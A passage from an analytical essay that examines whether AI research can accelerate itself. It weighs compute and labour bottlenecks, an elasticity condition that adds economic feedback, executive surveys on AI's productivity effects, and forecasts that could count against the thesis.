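| Relative prices | Engineers' pay rises faster than chip rents | Chip rents rise faster than pay | Experienced researchers' pay rises faster than other pay | Prices for expert-written data rise fastest |
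| Managers' estimates | More engineers would help most | Twice the compute would help far more than twice the staff | More experienced researchers would help most | Twice the staff and compute would help little |

An input's growing share of spending is, on its own, weak evidence that the input is the bottleneck. A laboratory may buy more chips because a shortage is holding up its research or because chips have become cheap. If the share, the price and the waiting time for chips all rise, scarcity is the likely reason. If the share rises while the price and the waiting time fall, the laboratory is more likely replacing other inputs with cheap compute. The 100-fold rise in the share of OpenAI's research compute used for coding inference is therefore hard to interpret. It shows that the company found AI coding worth the compute, but not what limited its research once it had the extra code.

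Waiting times are a more direct measure, and a laboratory could take them from its logs. At some companies, a growing backlog of code awaiting human review suggests that the bottleneck has moved from writing code to reviewing it. Queues can understate a compute shortage, because researchers may stop proposing large experiments once they know they won't get the chips. A laboratory should therefore also record the ideas that people drop for lack of compute.

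A shortage of data may be the easiest bottleneck to overlook, because improvements in data often count as algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most algorithmic progress comes from better data. They think better filtering of pretraining text brings a one-off gain, whereas AI could help create practice tasks for the later stages of training. The shortage of practice tasks might therefore ease as models improve, but reliable grading could remain scarce in fields where only experts can judge the results.

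Cunningham and colleagues propose asking managers about doubling staff, compute or both, and the answers could show whether σ is close to zero. In the calculation above, doubling labour alone adds 8 per cent to research effort if σ is 0.1, 41 per cent if σ is 1 and 47 per cent if σ is 2.58. No manager can guess accurately enough to tell 41 from 47. Asking about eight times the labour would separate the two higher values of σ better, since research effort should then be about 2.8 times its original level if σ is 1 and 3.9 times if σ is 2.58. Managers would find that increase harder to imagine, though laboratories that run thousands of agents may soon have some experience of it.

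The laboratory could ask the same managers again after each new model. Suppose they first expect a 40 per cent gain from twice the researchers and 30 per cent from twice the compute, and a year later 10 and 70 per cent. Even if all four guesses are inaccurate, a reversal that large would be good evidence that compute had become the bottleneck.

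## Whether the gains reach firms and the wider economy

A laboratory that runs short of compute can buy more if it has the money. In the economic form of the recursive-improvement thesis, that money comes from AI itself. A more capable model raises economic output, some of that output pays for more compute and data, and these make the next model more capable.

### Adding money to the loop

Cunningham and colleagues add this route to their condition for self-sustaining acceleration, which then has three parts:

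- Research: the loop inside the laboratory, from better algorithms through a more capable model to further discoveries.
- Purchases for training: a more capable model raises output, which pays for larger training runs and more data, which raise capability.
- Purchases for research: a more capable model raises output, which pays for more experiments and more AI researchers, who find better algorithms.

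Algorithmic efficiency accelerates by itself if the three parts add up to more than one:

a × c / (1 − φ) + y × (t + d) + a × y × (x + i) / (1 − φ) > 1

Each letter is an elasticity:

| Letter | A one per cent rise in | changes |
|---|---|---|
| φ | existing algorithmic efficiency | the rate of discovery, directly |
| a | algorithmic efficiency | capability |
| c | capability | the rate of discovery |
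| y | capability | output |
| t, d | training compute, data | capability |
| x, i | experiment compute, inference compute | the rate of discovery |

The formula assumes that φ is below one and that purchases of compute and data rise in proportion to output. The middle part involves no new algorithms, so in principle the acceleration could come from a richer economy buying more chips. If AI has no effect on output, y is zero and the formula reduces to the condition for the laboratory alone.

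Cunningham and colleagues haven't yet estimated this version, but their numbers for the laboratory loop allow a rough attempt. (The arithmetic is not theirs.) The research part is 0.56 with the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported, so the two kinds of purchases have to supply the other 0.44. Suppose that a and t are both 6.5, the return to research is 1, compute makes up two thirds of research spending, and data play no role. The purchases then contribute

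6.5 × y + 6.5 × y × 2/3 ≈ 10.8 × y

so y has to be about 0.04. In other words, each extra ECI point has to raise the output that pays for compute by about 4 per cent. With Kwa's 2.5-fold uplift the figure is about 6 per cent, and with a laboratory loop of 0.15, in the middle of Naam's range, it is about 8 per cent.

### One company's revenue and a country's output

How demanding 4 to 8 per cent per point is depends heavily on whether "output" means one AI company's revenue or a country's GDP.

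AI developers' revenue has grown about threefold a year, according to Cunningham and colleagues, and Anthropic's has grown much faster. If capability rises by 15 ECI points a year, threefold growth means revenue rises by 7 to 8 per cent per point. That rate meets the condition under the stronger estimates of the laboratory loop and is roughly at the threshold under Naam's.

This probably overstates the strength of the company loop, because revenue also grows for reasons other than capability. Customers are still discovering what older models could already do, and a company can grow by taking customers from a rival, which doesn't help the industry as a whole. If better models caused only half of the growth, the figure would be a little under 4 per cent per point, just below the level needed under the most favourable estimate.

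More revenue also doesn't always buy proportionally more compute. Todd writes that the price of compute used to fall by around 30 per cent a year, but rose by 30 per cent in four months in early 2026. If a laboratory's revenue doubles while chips become 30 per cent more expensive, it can buy only 54 per cent more chips. Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first quarter of 2026, an annualised growth rate of 81-fold. Todd doubts that this can last, because there isn't enough compute to serve the customers.

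For now, a laboratory can spend more than it earns because outside investors finance most of the spending. Cunningham and colleagues point out that y therefore partly measures how much more money investors will provide when a new model does well. This could make the loop stronger than revenue suggests, but also more fragile, since investors can change their minds even if the models stay the same.

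The loop through national output is far weaker. For GDP to rise by 4 per cent per ECI point, a year's progress of 15 points would have to make the economy about 80 per cent larger. In the largest survey described below, executives expect AI to raise their firms' output by 0.8 per cent over three years. If AI raised GDP at the same rate, the gain per ECI point would be less than one two-hundredth of the required 4 per cent. Spending a larger share of national output on compute would help for some years, but that share can't rise 200-fold.

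However, the company loop can run faster than the national one only for a while, unless AI makes the company's customers much richer. If a company's revenue started at $50 billion and tripled every year, it would exceed US GDP, roughly $30 trillion, in the sixth year.

### Research sectors that feed each other

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) reach a much more optimistic result about the national loop in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* They model several kinds of research, each of which can speed up the others. For instance, better chips help researchers develop better AI software, which helps engineers design better chips. In their model, the economy pays for research and chips out of its output.

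Automation matters in this model mainly because a richer country can build more computers but doesn't automatically have more researchers. When AI takes over a research task, higher output therefore leads to more work on that task, which can make up for ideas getting harder to find.

A January draft of the paper, *When Does Automating Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), gives the condition for faster-than-exponential growth in a simple form:

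f_Y + f_S / β_S + f_H / β_H + f_A / (α × β_A) > 1

Here f is the fraction of tasks that AI does in producing goods and services (Y), software research (S), chip research (H) and all other research (A). Each β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find in that field, and α is labour's share of income. The draft uses estimates of about 1 for software, 0.2 for chips and 3.1 for research in general. With α at 0.6, automating the same fraction f of tasks everywhere gives

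f × (1 + 1 + 5 + 0.54) = 7.54 × f

and the total passes one when f reaches about 13 per cent. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by the same four economists, gives this figure too, and adds that automating 8 per cent of tasks would be enough to double long-run growth.

Most of the effect comes from chips, because the difficulty of finding new ideas there has risen very slowly. The formula gives automating a task in chip research five times the weight of automating one in production (the figure in the column is about ten times).

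In the paper's best-known simulation, AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the tasks elsewhere, and output goes to infinity within six years. Under the formula, this scenario is close to the explosion threshold of 1. Fully automating software research contributes exactly 1, and the 5 per cent elsewhere adds 0.33. If β for software were 1.5 instead of 1, the total would be 0.99 and there would be no explosion. Davidson and colleagues call their estimate for software less certain than the others.

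They also assume that AI labour can replace human labour fairly easily (a σ of 1 in the bottleneck formulas). If it can't, each addition of AI labour adds less than the last, and growth slows. Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important, but find that growth can still explode if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough. If the total is only slightly above the threshold of one, output may still take many decades to explode.

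The rough calculation above uses what executives expect of AI over the next three years, whereas Davidson and colleagues model what would happen after AI had taken over a certain share of the work, so the two don't really contradict each other. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) describes a similar gap in the wider debate, between economists such as Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 2 per cent to US GDP over ten years, and others who find growth above 30 per cent a year plausible. To tell which outcome we are heading for, we need to know how much work AI does in ordinary firms and how much those firms gain from it.

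### What executives report

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence. It surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. 89 per cent said AI had made no difference to labour productivity at their firm over the past three years, and more than 90 per cent saw no effect on employment. Another version of the paper's abstract puts the share who saw no effect on either at over 80 per cent, which is compatible with these figures because some firms saw an effect on only one.

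The executives expect more from the next three years:

| Effect of AI on the firm | Past three years | Next three years |
|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity | +0.29% | +1.4% |
| Employment | None at over 90% of firms | −0.7% |
| Output | Not reported | +0.8% |

NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), a summary of the survey, reports that American executives expect AI to raise productivity by 2.3 per cent. Their employees expect a gain of 0.9 per cent and think that AI will create jobs at their firms.

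Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 finance executives at about the same time for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*. On average, the executives thought AI had raised labour productivity by 1.8 per cent in 2025 alone, six times the gain the other survey found over three years. The samples and questions differ, so we shouldn't read much into the exact ratio, but the gap shows how little agreement there is even on the size of past effects.

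Baslandze and colleagues also asked the same executives how AI had changed their firms' revenue and number of employees. Subtracting the percentage change in employees from the percentage change in revenue gives the approximate change in revenue per employee. By this measure, the gain in 2025 was about 0.8 per cent in high-skill services such as finance, and about 0.4 per cent in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services. The executives perceived a gain at least twice as large as these answers implied.

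Baslandze and colleagues think the likely reason is delay, because a better product takes time to bring in revenue. But the executives may also be misjudging AI's effect, as developers did in METR's first trial when they thought AI was saving them time but it was slowing them down. The executives' forecasts of sales and wages tend to be accurate, which makes them generally credible but doesn't show that they can tell how much of a change is due to AI.

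### Using AI and using it a lot

In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 69 per cent of all firms and 78 per cent of American firms used AI. The US Census Bureau puts the American share far lower, at about 18 per cent in November 2025 and 22 per cent in July 2026. Since the fourfold gap is for the same country and month, it must come mostly from the wording of the questions and the mix of firms. Larger firms use AI more, for example, so a survey with more of them gives a higher share.

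The rise in the Census figure is more useful than its level. The figure rose four points in eight months, which is steady growth but far slower than the growth in developers' revenue. Revenue can grow faster because existing customers can greatly increase their use of AI without changing the number of firms that use it.

Neither share measures how much AI a firm uses. A firm whose finance director asks a chatbot one question a week counts the same as one where AI agents answer most customer calls. Executives used AI for an average of about 1.5 hours a week, less than 4 per cent of a 40-hour week, and American employees for about 1.8 hours. Typical spending is also small. At the companies Baslandze and colleagues surveyed, the median planned AI investment for 2026 was $35,000, and the median revenue was $46 million.

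The 4 per cent measures hours of use, while the 13 per cent threshold of Davidson and colleagues refers to the share of tasks that AI does, so the two aren't directly comparable. Ten minutes with an agent could replace a day's work or none. Davidson and colleagues call the automation share observable, which is true in principle, but none of these surveys measures it.

Counting users will become even less informative. About 75 per cent of firms in the four countries expect to use AI within three years, so adoption has little room to grow. If adoption rises from 69 to 75 per cent and weekly use rises from 1.5 to 6 hours, total use grows more than fourfold, nearly all of it from longer weekly use.

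Yes-or-no questions about profit have the same weakness. McKinsey found in August 2026 that 37 per cent of companies reported any effect of AI on profit, the same share as before. This suggests that gains are not spreading quickly to new firms, but the share would also have stayed at 37 per cent if the gain at each of those firms had tripled.

Cunningham and colleagues want data that link AI use on particular tasks to the output of the same firm or sector, and that track how the link changes as models improve. Researchers could collect some of these data by asking the same firms every year how many hours of work AI does for them and comparing the answers with the firms' accounts.

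### What GDP adds and what it leaves out

Building data centres raises GDP whether or not anyone becomes more productive by using them. Suppose a company spends $100 billion on a data centre in the United States, $60 billion of it on imported chips. GDP rises by $40 billion that year. If the company spends the same amount the next year, it adds nothing to growth, and if it then halves its spending, it reduces growth.

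In the economic loop, capability raises output, which pays for chips. The causes run in the opposite direction when investors buy chips because they expect future revenue, though the resulting rise in output can look the same. It is therefore better to look for productivity gains in firms that use AI than in firms that build it. It helps that Baslandze and colleagues concentrate on the typical company rather than on AI developers.

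Output per worker can also rise simply because each worker has more equipment. Baslandze and colleagues find that this explains only a small part of the gains at the typical firm. Smaller firms in particular mostly pay for AI through subscriptions, which count as running costs rather than investment.

GDP also leaves out some benefits. If somebody pays $20 a month for a chatbot they value at $100 a month, GDP doesn't count the other $80. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments by Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2026), who offered people money to give up AI chatbots and estimated that the benefit to users is much larger than the chatbot companies' revenue.

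That omission is serious for the question of whether AI makes people better off. It matters much less for the feedback loop, because a benefit that nobody pays for doesn't provide money for chips. It would matter more if companies raised their prices and captured more of the benefit.

### Why the gains could come late

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics", a line that Fortune has applied to AI. Baslandze and colleagues report that productivity growth picked up in the 1990s, and that researchers have linked the gains to firms that had reorganised their work around computers. They also report that other economists still argued that computers never matched the great inventions of the past.

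Several survey results are consistent with AI being at the start of a similar delay. More than 40 per cent of firms in the finance executives' survey had not invested in AI by the end of 2025, and many small firms were only starting in 2026. Of those that hadn't invested, 42 per cent considered the technology too immature and 36 per cent said their staff weren't trained to use it. Both obstacles should shrink with time. The gains are also most closely associated with new products and better ways of reaching customers, which usually take longer to pay off than cutting costs.

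The same thing seems to happen in software, where AI has so far raised coding activity much more than releases. A firm may need to change how it reviews, approves and sells before faster work in one area makes a difference to the firm as a whole.

Supporters can use this argument to excuse any disappointing result, because they can always say that computers needed years and AI needs a few more. Solow's example also doesn't mean that every technology without visible gains will have large ones later.

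Official statistics won't quickly show whether the gains are reaching the wider economy, because productivity growth usually fluctuates a lot compared with the expected effect. US productivity growth stepped up in 2024 and 2025, and some economists give AI part of the credit, but Baslandze and colleagues consider its role unclear. Suppose annual productivity growth varies by about one percentage point from year to year for unrelated reasons. A gain of 1.4 per cent over three years is less than half a point a year, and it would take about 18 years of data to distinguish it from chance with reasonable confidence. A gain of one point a year would take about four years, and a gain of two points could stand out after one or two. We would therefore notice explosive growth from AI fairly soon, but we could easily miss the effect of an ordinary, useful technology for a decade.

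### When spending would outrun output

Spending on frontier models cannot keep growing at its recent rate for long. In their January draft, Davidson and colleagues estimate that the full cost of building a frontier model has grown about tenfold every two years for six years. If that continued, a single model would cost more than 1 per cent of US GDP in 2028 and around 10 per cent in 2030.

Nobody expects to get that far on the present path. Either AI raises output enough to pay for such models, or spending has to grow more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues call the second possibility "running out of GDP" and consider it one of the best arguments against acceleration.

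The slowdown could be large. If spending could grow only as fast as the economy, at 3 per cent a year, and compute again became 30 per cent cheaper each year, a laboratory could buy about 1.5 times as much compute each year as the year before. The compute used in the largest training runs has been growing four- to fivefold a year. At 4.5 ECI points per doubling, compute would add about 2.5 points a year to capability instead of 9 or more. Better algorithms would have to supply nearly all the remaining progress, and laboratories could run fewer experiments to find them.

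This limit is on the *growth* of spending, so it might apply well before anyone loses money on AI. Even profitable laboratories can't multiply their budgets several times a year once those budgets are large compared with the economy.

### What would count against the economic thesis

The forecasts in these surveys and in the January draft give some dates for checking the national version of the thesis.

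| By | Forecast or trend | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2027 | Finance executives expect revenue per employee in high-skill services to rise by more than 2 per cent in 2026 because of AI | The same executives report a gain that is still close to 0.8 per cent |
| End of 2028 | A frontier model costs more than 1 per cent of US GDP | Developers' revenue falls far behind their spending, and investors won't cover the difference |
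| January 2029 | Executives expect AI to add 1.4 per cent to productivity over three years | The reported gain is still close to 0.3 per cent, although models have become much more capable |

The last of these would be the most damaging. If AI capabilities improved rapidly for three more years with almost no effect on the firms that use AI, that would suggest y is close to zero for the economy as a whole. Supporters could still argue that the gains were delayed, but they would have to say what was holding them back and when that would change.

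Good results would prove much less, because the forecasts are so modest. If AI raises output by 0.8 per cent in three years, it is a useful technology, but the extra GDP is nowhere near enough to fund faster AI progress. Evidence for the economic loop would have to show that each new generation of models adds more to output than the last. If one year's progress in AI added half a percentage point to national growth, the next year's added one point and the following year's added two, the thesis would look strong even though the first gain was small.

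None of these results would refute an acceleration confined to AI research, which requires only the research part of the condition. That part does not include y, and the skills involved are narrow. An AI company can also triple its revenue without a noticeable effect on national statistics, since an increase from $10 billion to $30 billion is less than 0.1 per cent of US GDP. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled is therefore compatible with everything executives report about their own firms.

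Flat productivity could still slow the laboratories down later. Investors are paying for today's experiments because they expect AI to be worth a great deal to the rest of the economy, and they will probably provide less if it isn't. How much that would slow research depends on how easily AI labour can replace compute. If the elasticity of substitution between the two (σ) is close to zero, a cut in funding for experiments would slow research almost in proportion, even at a laboratory where AI did all the work.
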